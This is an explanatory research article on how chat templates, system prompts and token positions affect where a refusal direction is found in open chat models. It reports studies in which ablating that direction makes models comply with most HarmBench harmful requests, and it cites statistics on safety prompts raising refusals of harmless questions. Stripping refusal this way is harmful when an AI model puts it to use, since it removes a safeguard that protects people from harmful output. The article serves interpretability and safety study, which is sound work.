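# How chat templates, system prompts and end-of-instruction tokens affect where refusal is found inside language models

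## What a chat model reads, and how refusal is traced in it

A chat model is a large language model trained further to answer messages and to refuse some of them. In a refusal, the model responds to a harmful request with a reply that opens with "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, look for the internal states that produce such replies. They run a model on requests it refuses and requests it answers, then compare its activations, the numbers the network computes along the way. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, did this for 13 open chat models and found in each a single direction among the activations that controls much of the refusal behaviour. When they removed this direction, the model refused far less, and when they added it, the model refused harmless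 requests too.

Chat models expect a request to be wrapped in fixed text. Before recording activations, a researcher has to choose this wrapping, decide whether to put general instructions before the request, and pick the token at which to read the activations. Papers often leave these choices to an appendix, but they can matter. The activations at any point depend on everything the model has read so far, so a different wrapping could make refusal show up in a different layer, at a different token or along a different direction. Researchers have to test which findings hold up under such a change.

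### From a message to a sequence of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation or control marks, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes probabilities for the next one. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used library for running open models, stresses that a chat model still only continues a sequence. The user's program stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant), and the chat template turns the list into one string with control tokens that mark who is speaking.

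Developers fine-tune each model on one such format, its native template. Even models with the same base model can use different markers, and Hugging Face gives the example of two models built on Mistral-7B. It says such models perform drastically worse with the wrong markers.

A formatted prompt begins with the template's opening tokens, with the system prompt, if there is one, among them. The user's instruction comes next, followed by the post-instruction tokens, which sit between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, call these last tokens the template region. In most formats, this region contains an assistant header, the few tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn.

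The table shows one harmless request in four formats, without a system prompt. Each column lists the tokens from top to bottom in the order the model receives them. Positions count backwards from −1, the last prompt token before the reply. The formats come from Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* for Llama-2 and Llama-3, Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* and Qwen's *Key Concepts*.

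| | Llama-2 Chat | Llama-3 Instruct | Gemma, up to version 3 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | start-of-sequence token, opening instruction tag | start-of-text token, header naming the user, blank line | start-of-sequence token, start-of-turn marker, "user", line break | start-of-turn marker, "user", line break |
| Request | What is the capital of France? | What is the capital of France? | What is the capital of France? | What is the capital of France? |
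| −5 | (the request's own question mark) | end-of-turn marker | end-of-turn marker | end-of-turn marker |
| −4 | opening bracket of the closing tag | marker that opens a header | line break | line break |
| −3 | slash | "assistant" | start-of-turn marker | start-of-turn marker |
| −2 | the tag's letters | marker that closes a header | "model" | "assistant" |
| −1 | closing bracket | double line break | line break | line break |

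The counts depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The token numbers in hamel.dev's *Tokenization Gotchas* show that Llama-2's closing tag, which looks like a single mark, is four ordinary tokens. In the other three formats, each control mark is one token. For Qwen, *How to understand the special tokens?*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, lists the start-of-turn marker as token 151644 and the end-of-turn marker as 151645. The totals of five also assume that each role word, and each line break or double line break, is one token. Arditi and colleagues' results fit that assumption for Llama-3 and for Yi, a family that shares Qwen's markers, because they report a direction read at position −5 among the post-instruction tokens in both. For Gemma, the count of five is based only on the assumption, so anyone relying on it should print the token numbers.

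Small formatting differences can shift the numbering of token positions. Arditi and colleagues print their Llama-2 template with a space after the closing tag. In the complete conversation that hamel.dev decodes, that space is part of the first token of the reply. If a prompt ends right after the space, the tokenizer may make the space a separate fifth token, which would put the space at position −1 instead of the closing bracket. hamel.dev also shows two programs giving the same opening bracket different token IDs, 518 and 29961, because one tokenized the pieces of text before joining them and the other joined them first. In another of its examples, a line break before a control token disappears.

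A setting in the Transformers library matters more because it controls whether the template adds the assistant header. When it is off, position −1 in Llama-3 is the end-of-turn marker, and the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. According to Hugging Face's page, Llama models have no tokens before the reply, so the setting has no effect on them. That fits Llama-2, but on Meta's page for Llama-3, every prompt ends with the assistant header.

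### What one token can contain about another

All these models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector of numbers per token position and updates it layer by layer, and the running value of that vector is the residual stream. Write $\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}$ for the residual stream at position $i$ at the start of layer $l$. It begins as the token's embedding, a vector that the model looks up from the token's number. Each layer then adds two outputs to it, one from an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and one from a feed-forward block (MLP), which works on a single position:

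$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} = \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(\mathbf{x}_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad \mathbf{x}_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The subscript $1{:}i$ indicates causal attention. Position $i$ attends only to positions 1 to $i$, because a mask sets the attention weight of every later position to zero.

The template's opening tokens come before the instruction, so their activations are the same whether the user asks about France or about something harmful. Leong and colleagues therefore leave them out of their analysis and look only at the template region after the instruction.

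A system prompt also precedes the instruction and contains nothing about it. But every later position can draw on the system prompt, so adding one can change the activations at the instruction and at all the post-instruction tokens, even though the text of both stays the same.

The post-instruction tokens are a good place to compare harmful and harmless requests because the tokens, and therefore their embeddings, are the same for every request. Leaving aside how a model encodes position, the average activation at each of these tokens is the same for both kinds of request at the start of the first layer. Any later difference must come from the instruction through attention, either directly or through an earlier post-instruction token.

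The last instruction token gives a less controlled comparison, because requests end in different tokens. Arditi and colleagues print five sample instructions from each of their training sets. Four of the five harmful ones end without punctuation, and three of the five harmless ones end with it. Ten examples are weak evidence about the full sets, but if the pattern held throughout, the comparison would reflect differences in punctuation as well as harm.

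### How researchers extract a direction and test it

The usual tool for extraction is difference-in-means. The researcher runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones (Arditi and colleagues used 128 of each), averages the activations in each set at one layer and one position, and subtracts:

$$\mathbf{r}_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{\mathbf{t}\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}}}\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(\mathbf{t}) \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{\mathbf{t}\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}}\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(\mathbf{t})$$

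The length of the result measures how far apart the two averages are, and researchers write its direction as the unit vector $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$. Each combination of layer and position has its own vector, so a model with 32 layers and five post-instruction tokens yields 160 candidates. Arditi and colleagues tested each candidate on held-out prompts and picked one per model.

A vector that separates two sets of prompts need not have anything to do with what the model does next, so researchers intervene. In activation addition they add the vector to the residual stream at the layer it came from and see whether the model now refuses harmless requests:

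$$\mathbf{x}^{(l)\prime} = \mathbf{x}^{(l)} + \mathbf{r}^{(l)}$$

In directional ablation they remove the component of each activation that lies along the direction:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{x}$$

The number $\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{x}$ is how much of $\mathbf{x}$ points along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, and the subtraction reduces that amount to zero. If the model then rarely refuses harmful requests, it needed the direction to refuse. A vector that passes both tests is a refusal direction.

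In the simplest case, a system prompt would add the same vector $\mathbf{c}$ to the activation at some layer and position, whatever the request. Both averages would then contain $\mathbf{c}$, so the subtraction would cancel it and leave the difference-in-means vector unchanged. But $\mathbf{c}$ would still affect the interventions. Ablation would delete the part of $\mathbf{c}$ along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, and activation addition would start from a shifted point, so the same added vector might now be too weak or stronger than necessary. In a real network, the effect of a system prompt may not be constant, because attention weights depend on all the text so far and the feed-forward blocks are non-linear. A system prompt could also change how strongly a harmful request registers, in which case the extracted vector would change too.

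Activation patching needs no direction. The researcher takes two inputs, records an activation $\mathbf{r}$ (here any internal vector) while the model processes one of them, inserts it into the run on the other, and measures how much some number $m$ changes. Leong and colleagues write this indirect effect as

$$\mathrm{IE}(m;\mathbf{r};x_{\text{clean}},x_{\text{patch}}) = m\big(x_{\text{clean}}\,|\,\mathrm{do}(\mathbf{r}=\mathbf{r}_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

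When $x_{\text{clean}}$ is a harmful request, $x_{\text{patch}}$ is a harmless one and $m$ is the model's probability of complying, a large value means that the activation at that position strongly affects whether the model complies. The method needs a rule for matching positions between the two inputs. Leong and colleagues paired harmful and harmless instructions of equal token length, separately for each model's tokenizer, so that every position had a counterpart. Within one template, the post-instruction tokens line up when counted from the end. They may not line up across different templates, so a researcher patching from one format into another has to decide which tokens correspond.

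All of these methods also need a measure of refusal, which can itself depend on the format. Arditi and colleagues searched full replies for stock refusal phrases. For quick comparisons, they took the few tokens that usually begin a refusal in the given model, added up their probabilities at the last prompt token to get $P$, and computed the log-odds, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$. This works as long as the next token is the first word of the answer. If the template leaves out the assistant header, or if the model reasons before answering, the formula measures something else.

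### What a template may insert unasked

A chat template may add a default system prompt when a researcher supplies none. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) gives the default for the Qwen-2.5 series as "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." Qwen-3 dropped this default, as Qwen's documentation confirms. Unless a paper reports the text the software actually produced, "no system prompt" in its methods section can therefore mean different inputs for the two generations.

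The first generation has the same ambiguity. PaddleNLP's *Multi-Turn Dialogue Fine-Tuning Tutorial* gives Qwen-14B-Chat the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." Arditi and colleagues also studied a 14-billion-parameter Qwen chat model, but the template they print starts with the user's turn. Someone repeating their extraction with another program's defaults could add a system prompt that their template doesn't include.

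Some formats include a date. Meta's *Llama 3.1*, a page that also covers the prompt format of Llama 3.2, gives a format whose system header has one line for the month in which the model's knowledge ends and another for today's date. The page does not state whether the template adds these lines when the caller gives no system message. If an installation adds them and takes the date from the computer's clock, the tokens before the instruction change from day to day, which slightly changes the activations after the instruction.

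If a model has no system role, the system prompt must go elsewhere in the template. Google's page for Gemma up to version 3 says that these models support only the user and model roles, and tells developers to put system-level instructions in the first user message. In the thread *How can I input the sys message for the gemma instruct model?*, a reply from Google's organisation on Hugging Face says that the first Gemma was trained without system instructions. Users have tried other placements. In *System prompts CAN be enabled with this model*, for example, lunahr posted an altered Gemma 2 template that puts the text before the first turn, outside any speaker's message. The text is the same in both placements, but only Google's marks it as part of the user's message. Llama-2 also puts the system text inside the user's block, but encloses it in special tags.

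Tokens can also be inserted after the instruction, where most studies of refusal take their measurements. When a user switches off Qwen-3's reasoning mode, the template adds an empty thinking block after the assistant header. Position −1 is then the end of that block, and the line break after "assistant", which is at −1 in the table, moves to an earlier position. Software can also add tokens at the front by accident. Hugging Face warns that templates already contain the special tokens a model needs, so a program that formats the text first and tokenizes it later may add them again.

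Newer models have changed the formats again. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* lists a new system role and new turn markers, and the Llama 4 page of Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists new names for the header and end-of-turn tokens. If a study identifies a reading position by its token's name, that position may have no exact counterpart in the next generation of the same model family.

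### Four separate choices

Any claim about where refusal is found in a chat model depends on four choices: the template, the system prompt, the position researchers read and the position they intervene on. Papers tend to report these choices as one set-up, but researchers can vary them separately, at least in part. Some benchmarking software already separates some of them. lm-evaluation-harness' *chat templates* describes separate options for applying the model's template, supplying a system instruction and adding text that begins the reply.

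The system prompt is the easiest to vary alone, since the native template and reading position can stay the same. Changing the template is messier because it replaces the tokens at which researchers read. They could keep the same position number (−5), the same function (the end-of-turn marker) or the same place in the sequence (the last token before the reply), but the table shows that these can be different tokens. Llama-2's prompt, for example, has no end-of-turn marker after the request, and its position −5 falls inside the user's text. A format condition is the combination of template, system prompt and reading position. Researchers set the template and system prompt once when extracting a direction and again when testing it, and the two settings need not match.

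The choice of where to intervene is the one most easily confused with the choice of where to read. Arditi and colleagues take their vector from a single post-instruction token, but they add it at every position of one layer and ablate it at every position of every layer. Their ablation result is good evidence that the direction matters somewhere in the model. It does not show that refusal happens at the token where they found the vector, because the same intervention also changes the instruction tokens and the reply. To support a claim about where refusal happens, a researcher has to intervene at only some positions.

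## The single-direction study: how the reading position was chosen

Arditi and colleagues chose which post-instruction token to read in each model by searching over layers and tokens, rather than deciding in advance. The meaning of the reported position therefore depends on which candidates they allowed and how they scored them.

### The search

They scored each candidate vector on 32 harmful and 32 harmless validation prompts, separate from the 128 of each kind they had used to compute it. Each prompt was in the model's native template with no system prompt. They added system prompts only later, when testing Llama-2 and Qwen models with the direction removed.

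Every candidate gets three scores:

- The bypass score measures whether the model needs the direction to refuse. The researchers ablate the candidate, run the harmful validation prompts and average the log-odds refusal metric. A low score means the model has mostly stopped refusing.
- The induce score measures whether the direction is enough to cause refusal. They add the candidate at its own layer, run the harmless prompts and average the same metric. Here a high score means the model has started refusing.
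- The KL score measures side effects. They run the harmless prompts with and without ablation and compare the model's probabilities for the next token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

The winner is the candidate with the lowest bypass score among those that pass three filters. For a model with $L$ layers:

$$(i^*,l^*)=\arg\min_{i,\,l}\ \mathrm{bypass}(i,l)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{induce}(i,l)>0,\quad \mathrm{KL}(i,l)<0.1,\quad l<0.8L$$

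The first filter drops vectors that cannot produce refusal, and the second drops vectors whose ablation disturbs ordinary answers. The third excludes the last fifth of the layers, because a vector close to the output may encode little more than the word "I". Ablating such a vector would stop the model from writing "I" without affecting whatever made it refuse. In Llama-3 8B, the third filter alone leaves about 130 of the 160 candidates.

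The search uses two causal tests. It ranks candidates by their bypass score and only requires their induce score to clear a threshold of zero. Llama-3 70B's winning direction barely clears it, with an induce score of 0.126. That is a log-odds, so it corresponds to a probability of about 53%, compared with 50% at the threshold. With a slightly stricter threshold, the search would have chosen another candidate, possibly at another token.

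### A metric that sees one token

All three scores depend on the model's prediction for the first token of the reply. For most model families, Arditi and colleagues counted only "I" as a sign of refusal, as in "I cannot". For Qwen they also counted "As", as in "As an AI". Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) object in *COSMIC* that such a list misclassifies some replies, because a reply can open with "I" and go on to help, or open with "Here's" and go on to explain why the model won't.

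The end of the template matters because it affects which token the reply starts with. Llama-2's vocabulary has one token for "I" and another for "I" with a space in front of it. If the prompt ends at the closing bracket of the instruction tag, a refusal would normally begin with the version that includes the space. If the prompt also contains the space after the tag as a separate token, the version without it is more likely. A metric that counts only one of these tokens could show little refusal in one of the formats even though the model still refuses.

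An instruction inside the user's message can also change the first token. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B questions about hazardous knowledge in both open-ended and multiple-choice form. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice version, even when they usually refused the same question in open-ended form. The first token of the multiple-choice responses was nearly always an answer letter, so the probability of "I" stayed close to zero.

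A first-token metric alone cannot distinguish a change in how the reply starts from a change in the model's internal state. Epifantsev and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the model's activations and the refusal direction, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. At layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B, the questions that the model mostly refused had a similarity of about 0.11 to 0.12 in open-ended form and about 0.035 to 0.038 in multiple-choice form, close to the 0.03 of harmless prompts. The internal signal therefore fell along with the metric, which suggests that the metric had not simply missed refusal that was still present. In Qwen3-8B the difference was much weaker and noisier.

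### Which tokens won

The table gives the winning position for each model, the token found there, and the layer.

| Model | Position | Token at that position | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | −1 | line break after "assistant" | 15 of 24 |
| Qwen 7B | −1 | line break after "assistant" | 17 of 32 |
| Qwen 14B | −1 | line break after "assistant" | 23 of 40 |
| Qwen 72B | −1 | line break after "assistant" | 62 of 80 |
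| Yi 6B | −5 | end-of-turn marker | 20 of 32 |
| Yi 34B | −1 | line break after "assistant" | 37 of 60 |
| Gemma 2B | −2 | "model" | 10 of 18 |
| Gemma 7B | −1 | line break after "model" | 14 of 28 |
| Llama-2 7B | −1 | closing bracket of the tag, or the space after it | 14 of 32 |
| Llama-2 13B | −1 | closing bracket of the tag, or the space after it | 26 of 40 |
| Llama-2 70B | −1 | closing bracket of the tag, or the space after it | 21 of 80 |
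| Llama-3 8B | −5 | end-of-turn marker | 12 of 32 |
| Llama-3 70B | −5 | end-of-turn marker | 25 of 80 |

Nine of the 13 winners are at the last prompt token, just before the reply. But in both Llama-3 models and Yi 6B, the winner is at the end-of-turn marker, right after the user's text. Causal attention prevents the assistant header from affecting the activations there, so in these three models a working refusal direction is readable before the model has processed the tokens that open its own turn.

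The chat template alone does not determine which token position is selected. Yi 6B and Yi 34B share a template, but their selected positions are at opposite ends of the post-instruction tokens. The two Gemma models also share a template, and their positions differ by one. The selected layer can vary even when the template and position are the same. Among the Llama-2 models, it is about a quarter of the way through the 70B model and about two thirds of the way through the 13B model.

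The two Yi models differ in size, but other differences between them may also matter. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave 150 small models the same safety training and compared which adversarial prompts each one failed to refuse. These failures correlated at 0.984 on average between models from the same pretraining run, and at 0.811 between models from separate runs that used the same data but different random seeds. The study measured behaviour, so it does not show whether the best reading position also varies between runs. Still, the variation it found makes it risky to attribute the Yi difference to size when there is only one model of each size. Chang and colleagues have released the weights of their safety-trained models, so someone could run the search on models with the same size and safety training to see how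 much the best reading position varies.

### How easily the winner changes

Siu and colleagues repeated the search with more prompts, 180 of each kind for training and 100 for validation. The search again chose position −5 at layer 12 for Llama-3 8B and position −1 at layer 14 for Gemma 7B, the two models that were also in the original study. This is good evidence that, at least for these two models, the original result was not due to chance in the choice of 32 validation prompts, although both studies drew their prompts from largely the same datasets.

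The picture changes when the intervention changes. Siu and colleagues kept the refusal-token scoring but replaced ordinary ablation and addition with affine concept editing (ACE), a method by Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose. Ordinary ablation sets the component along the direction to zero. ACE sets it to its average value on harmless prompts instead, and does so at a single layer. Both versions of the search produced a winner in six models, and in four of them the position moved:

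- In Llama-3 8B it went from −5 at layer 12 to −1 at layer 11.
- In Llama-3.1 70B it went from −5 at layer 25 to −1 at layer 41.
- In Qwen2.5 72B it went from −3 at layer 50 to −4 at layer 57.
- In Gemma 2 9B it went from −1 to −2, both at layer 23.

Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 7B kept the same position and layer. In some models, the selected candidate also changes when candidates are scored by comparing activations instead of refusal tokens. I put a lot of weight on these comparisons because the result changes while the model and its input format stay fixed. If refusal were located at one token and the search found it there, switching between setting a component to zero and setting it to its average on harmless prompts should not move the selected position from one end of the template to the other.

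Noise in the vectors is probably not the main reason. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reports a resampling test at one site, layer 20 and position −2. Vectors computed from only 32 prompts of each kind had a mean cosine similarity of 0.96 with the vector from the full data, and the lowest similarity in 100 resamples was 0.90. A difference-in-means vector can therefore be very stable at a given site, but the ranking of sites can still be fragile because several stable vectors may have almost the same bypass score.

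In a forum discussion of the original study, one user who had experimented with first-generation Qwen and Qwen2.5 models reported that different post-instruction tokens gave refusal directions at different layers. Each direction seemed to work when the user ablated it in the layers around the one it came from. The user gave no scores by position and could not get the model to refuse harmless requests by adding the direction, so these directions may pass only one of the two causal tests. Still, the observation is consistent with the idea that several positions contain a usable refusal direction and the search selects the one that scores best.

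*single direction vs low rank refusal in small llms*, another forum post, examines how the vectors change with depth in Qwen-1.8B-Chat. The directions differ quite a lot between early layers and become stable from roughly layer 14 onwards. Arditi and colleagues selected the direction at layer 15 for that model, near the start of this stable range. If neighbouring layers give nearly the same vector, the exact layer chosen matters little. The post also reports small differences between vectors computed from batched prompts and those computed one prompt at a time. Their cosine similarity was above 0.95 at most layers, with a modest dip around layers 7 to 10.

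### What later papers read

Later work has kept the difference-in-means method, but not always the search. According to Siu and colleagues, the original ACE study used only the last prompt token and chose the layer by manual inspection. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) also read only the last token of each prompt, using 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts, and calculated the extraction layers from the model's depth. The table compares some of these conventions.

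| Study | Reading position | Layer | System prompt during extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | best of all post-instruction tokens | chosen by the same search | none |
| Siu and colleagues | best of the last five tokens | chosen by the search | none supplied |
| Zhong and Li | −1 | set by model depth | "You are a helpful assistant." |
| Epifantsev and colleagues | −5 in Llama-3.1-8B, −1 in Qwen3-8B | 11 and 16 for the main comparison | unconfirmed |
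| *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* | −2 | 20 | unconfirmed |

Three of these studies include Llama-3.1-8B. Siu and colleagues repeated the original search, which picked token position −5 at layer 11. Epifantsev and colleagues also read position −5 and found the strongest signal at layer 11. Zhong and Li read position −1 with a system prompt and chose layer 14 for adding the refusal direction. All three groups call the resulting vector the refusal direction. The vectors may well be similar, but confirming this would require computing the cosine between them. If they differ, the cause could be the token, the system prompt or the layer, since all three changed together.

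The same problem affects comparisons between models within one paper. Epifantsev and colleagues found a clear drop along the refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B and only a weak one in Qwen3-8B, but they read the two models at different positions. The Qwen model also refused far fewer questions to begin with, which is another possible explanation for the difference. Reading both models at both positions would help separate the two explanations.

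Even when researchers supply no system prompt, a model may still receive one. Siu and colleagues state that they evaluated all models without system prompts, but two of their models belong to the Qwen2.5 series, which has a default system prompt. Their rule of taking the last five tokens would also not transfer cleanly to Llama-2, where position −5 can fall inside the user's request.

### What a best position can support

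The search strongly supports the claim that each of the 13 models has at least one refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues tested the selected vectors on prompts they had not used in the selection, because picking the best of many candidates can make a weak effect look strong. The token each vector came from hardly matters for this claim. Searching over positions is a sensible way to find a good vector, and reading only position −1 could have missed a better one in four of the models.

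We can conclude much less about where refusal is located. The search considered only post-instruction tokens and the first four fifths of the network's layers, so every winner had to come from there. It could not have picked a token in the user's request, however well a vector from that token might have worked.

When the selected direction comes from position −1, that vector had the lowest bypass score among the candidates that passed the filters. Earlier tokens may still have usable directions. The second-best candidate might be nearly tied or far behind, and it might come from any other position. A selection at −5 supports a somewhat stronger inference, because causal attention rules out any contribution from the assistant header. It still shows only that the information is available at that token. The model might use it there, pass it on to later tokens, or compute it again closer to the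 reply.

The search already scores every candidate, so a paper could report the best bypass score at each position, with the matching induce and KL scores, for almost no extra work. For Yi 6B and Yi 34B, those scores would help readers tell whether the two models really differ or whether the top positions scored so closely in each model that small differences decided the choice.

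## Llama-2 and Qwen: a system prompt added after the refusal direction is removed

Arditi and colleagues found their refusal directions without a system prompt. They then removed the direction from each of six Llama-2 and Qwen models and gave the model 159 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, once with its default system prompt and once without it. The runs with the system prompt are a format transfer, because they test a direction in a different format from the one it was found in.

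The table gives the percentage of requests that each edited model complied with.

| Edited model | Without system prompt | With default system prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 79.9% | 22.6% | −57.3 points |
| Llama-2 13B | 61.0% | 6.9% | −54.1 points |
| Llama-2 70B | 62.9% | 4.4% | −58.5 points |
| Qwen 7B | 74.8% | 79.2% | +4.4 points |
| Qwen 14B | 74.8% | 84.3% | +9.5 points |
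| Qwen 72B | 79.2% | 78.0% | −1.2 points |

In Llama-2, the result depends heavily on whether the system prompt is included. The edited 70B model complied with 100 of the 159 requests without the system prompt, but only 7 with it. A researcher who ran only one of these tests could conclude that the direction controls most of refusal or that it has little to do with it, depending on the test.

Adding the system prompt hardly changes the Qwen models' compliance. The largest change, in Qwen 14B, is an increase of about twice its standard error (the typical size of a chance error), if we treat the two runs as independent. The changes in the other two models are within one standard error.

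### Swapping the prompts

Qwen's default system prompt is "You are a helpful assistant." Llama-2's is a safety prompt, which tells the model how to behave safely. The table therefore compares two kinds of prompt as well as two kinds of model.

To separate the effect of the prompt's wording from that of the model, Arditi and colleagues gave Llama-2's safety prompt to the edited Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Compared with Qwen's default system prompt, compliance fell from 79.2% to 75.5% in the smaller model and from 84.3% to 78.0% in the larger, a difference of 6 and 10 requests out of 159. The large drops in Llama-2, however, were measured against no system prompt. By that comparison, compliance with the safety prompt was slightly higher in both Qwen models (75.5% and 78.0%, against 74.8%). So the wording of Llama-2's prompt does not by itself produce refusals in a model that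 has lost its refusal direction, and its effect also depends on the model.

Qwen 7B and 14B may be poor at following system prompts. When Qwen released its 72B and 1.8B chat models in November 2023, it said it had strengthened the system prompt capabilities of those two and did not mention the 7B or 14B models. The 72B model card says a system prompt can set role play, language style, tasks and behaviour, among other things. That makes the 72B model the better candidate for the swap. We can learn little from its result in the table, because a prompt that only asks for a helpful assistant gives the model no reason to refuse.

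### How much of the spread is chance

Arditi and colleagues also ran each family's edited 7B model with 12 system prompts. Llama-2 7B complied with 30.0% of requests on average, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points across prompts. Qwen 7B complied with 76.7% on average, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points.

Some spread would appear even if the prompts made no difference, because 159 requests are only a sample. The standard error of a compliance rate $p$ measured on $n$ requests is

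$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.30\times 0.70}{159}}\approx 0.036$$

The standard error is about 3.6 points for Llama-2 7B at its mean rate. The spread between prompts is more than six times as large, so chance in the choice of requests cannot explain it. For Qwen 7B, the standard error is about 3.4 points and the spread is less than twice that. Subtracting the sampling variance from the observed variance leaves a standard deviation due to the prompts of about 23 points in Llama-2 7B and about 5 in Qwen 7B. The choice of prompt therefore seems to affect Qwen a little and Llama-2 nearly five times as much.

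This calculation treats the runs as independent samples, but the researchers can compare the same requests under every prompt. Counting how many requests switch from refusal to compliance would give a more precise estimate, which would help most with Qwen, where the effects are small.

The Llama-2 mean of 30% also depends on which prompts are on the list. Two of the 12 conditions are no system prompt and an empty one. If the condition with no system prompt scored 79.9%, as it did in the main test, the other 11 averaged about 25%, with a standard deviation of 18 or 19 points. That standard deviation is still about five times the sampling error, so the presence or absence of a prompt doesn't explain all of the spread. The empty prompt is a useful control if the software still prints Llama-2's system tags around it, because this changes the format without giving any instruction. Compliance near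 80% in that condition would suggest that the prompt's words, rather than the tags, affect compliance.

### What safety prompts do in unedited models

These results come from models with part of their refusal mechanism removed. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) studied safety prompts, including Llama-2's default, in eight intact chat models of about 7 billion parameters, none of them a Qwen model. The researchers asked whether a safety prompt helps a model recognise harm or only makes it more likely to refuse.

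They wrote 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions in pairs, using the same verb in both questions of a pair and keeping the average lengths nearly equal, so that format would not distinguish harmful questions from harmless ones. They ran every question without a safety prompt and with each of three safety prompts, sampled 20 replies per run, and recorded the top-layer activation at the last prompt token. To plot these activations, they reduced them to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most.

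Harmful and harmless questions already fell into largely separate groups without a safety prompt. Adding any of the three prompts moved both groups in similar directions but did not make them noticeably easier to separate. Zheng and colleagues fitted a second boundary, between questions the models tended to refuse and questions they tended to answer, and found that the prompts usually moved the groups partly towards the refusing side.

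The replies changed in the same way. Intact Llama-2 refused 4% of harmless questions without a safety prompt and 21% with its default one. It complied with no harmful questions in any condition, so the default prompt could not increase its refusals of them. Removing the refusal direction makes such an increase possible, which is one reason the default prompt appears so much more powerful in the edited models.

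Some of the other models in the study resemble edited Llama-2 more closely. Orca-2's developers disclosed no extensive safety training, and the model complied with 54% of the harmful questions without a safety prompt and 2% with Llama-2's safety prompt. For a version of OpenChat, the figures were 58% and 3%. A chat model can therefore comply with many harmful questions by default and still refuse most of them when the system prompt tells it to. Edited Llama-2 7B fits this pattern, with corresponding figures of 79.9% and 22.6%.

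The evidence about activations has two weaknesses. Zheng and colleagues fitted their refusal boundary to data that included the prompted questions. Because the prompts raised refusal, the fitted direction would tend to point partly the way the prompts move activations. Zheng and colleagues also read the top layer, which Arditi and colleagues excluded from their search, so the two groups' refusal directions may differ.

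Zheng and colleagues also trained safety prompts, which gives better evidence that the direction matters. They trained the prompt's embeddings to move harmful questions towards refusal and harmless ones away from it. On a separate set of harmful questions, average compliance across the eight models fell from 9.8% with the original prompt to 1.6% with the trained one. When they left out the training term for refusal but kept the one for recognising harm, compliance was still 7.8%. This fits their conclusion that the models already recognised the harmful questions but had to be moved towards refusing them.

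A larger behavioural study reaches a similar result with newer models. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models with eight families of system prompt, such as prompts that stress direct answers, refusal or asking for clarification. They borrowed two measures from signal detection theory. If $H$ is the share of unsafe requests a model refuses, $F$ the share of safe requests it refuses, and $z$ the function that converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, then

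$$d' = z(H)-z(F), \qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H)+z(F)\big]$$

A higher $d'$ means the model's refusals separate unsafe from safe requests better. A lower $c$ means it refuses more of both. The prompt family had a much larger effect on $c$ than on $d'$ (partial eta squared, a measure of the share of variance explained, was 0.286 for $c$ and 0.080 for $d'$). The average $c$ fell from 0.553 with prompts that stress answering to 0.302 with prompts that stress refusal, and it fell in all 13 models. At a $d'$ of 2.36, close to the study's average, this corresponds to a rise in refusals from 73% to 81% of unsafe requests and from 4% to 7% of safe ones. More explicit prompts also lowered $c$ without reliably changing $d'$.

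Both measures depend on a language model's labels, and a human rater agreed with only 72 of 105 of them. Most disagreements involved replies that offered a safe alternative. The three proprietary models were also tested on no more than 30 requests each, compared with 850 for the open ones. The more important limit for tracing refusal is that $d'$ measures how a model responds, so a model that detected every harmful request but refused none would score zero. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) also reports that system prompts stressing safety made models refuse more harmless requests, although never all of them.

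### Three explanations for the Llama-2 result

The edit removed the direction at every token position, including those of the system prompt, so any effect the safety prompt has on edited Llama-2 must come through activations outside that direction. The original claim that one direction controls refusal therefore holds for these models without a system prompt but fails with their default prompt. What lies outside the direction is less clear.

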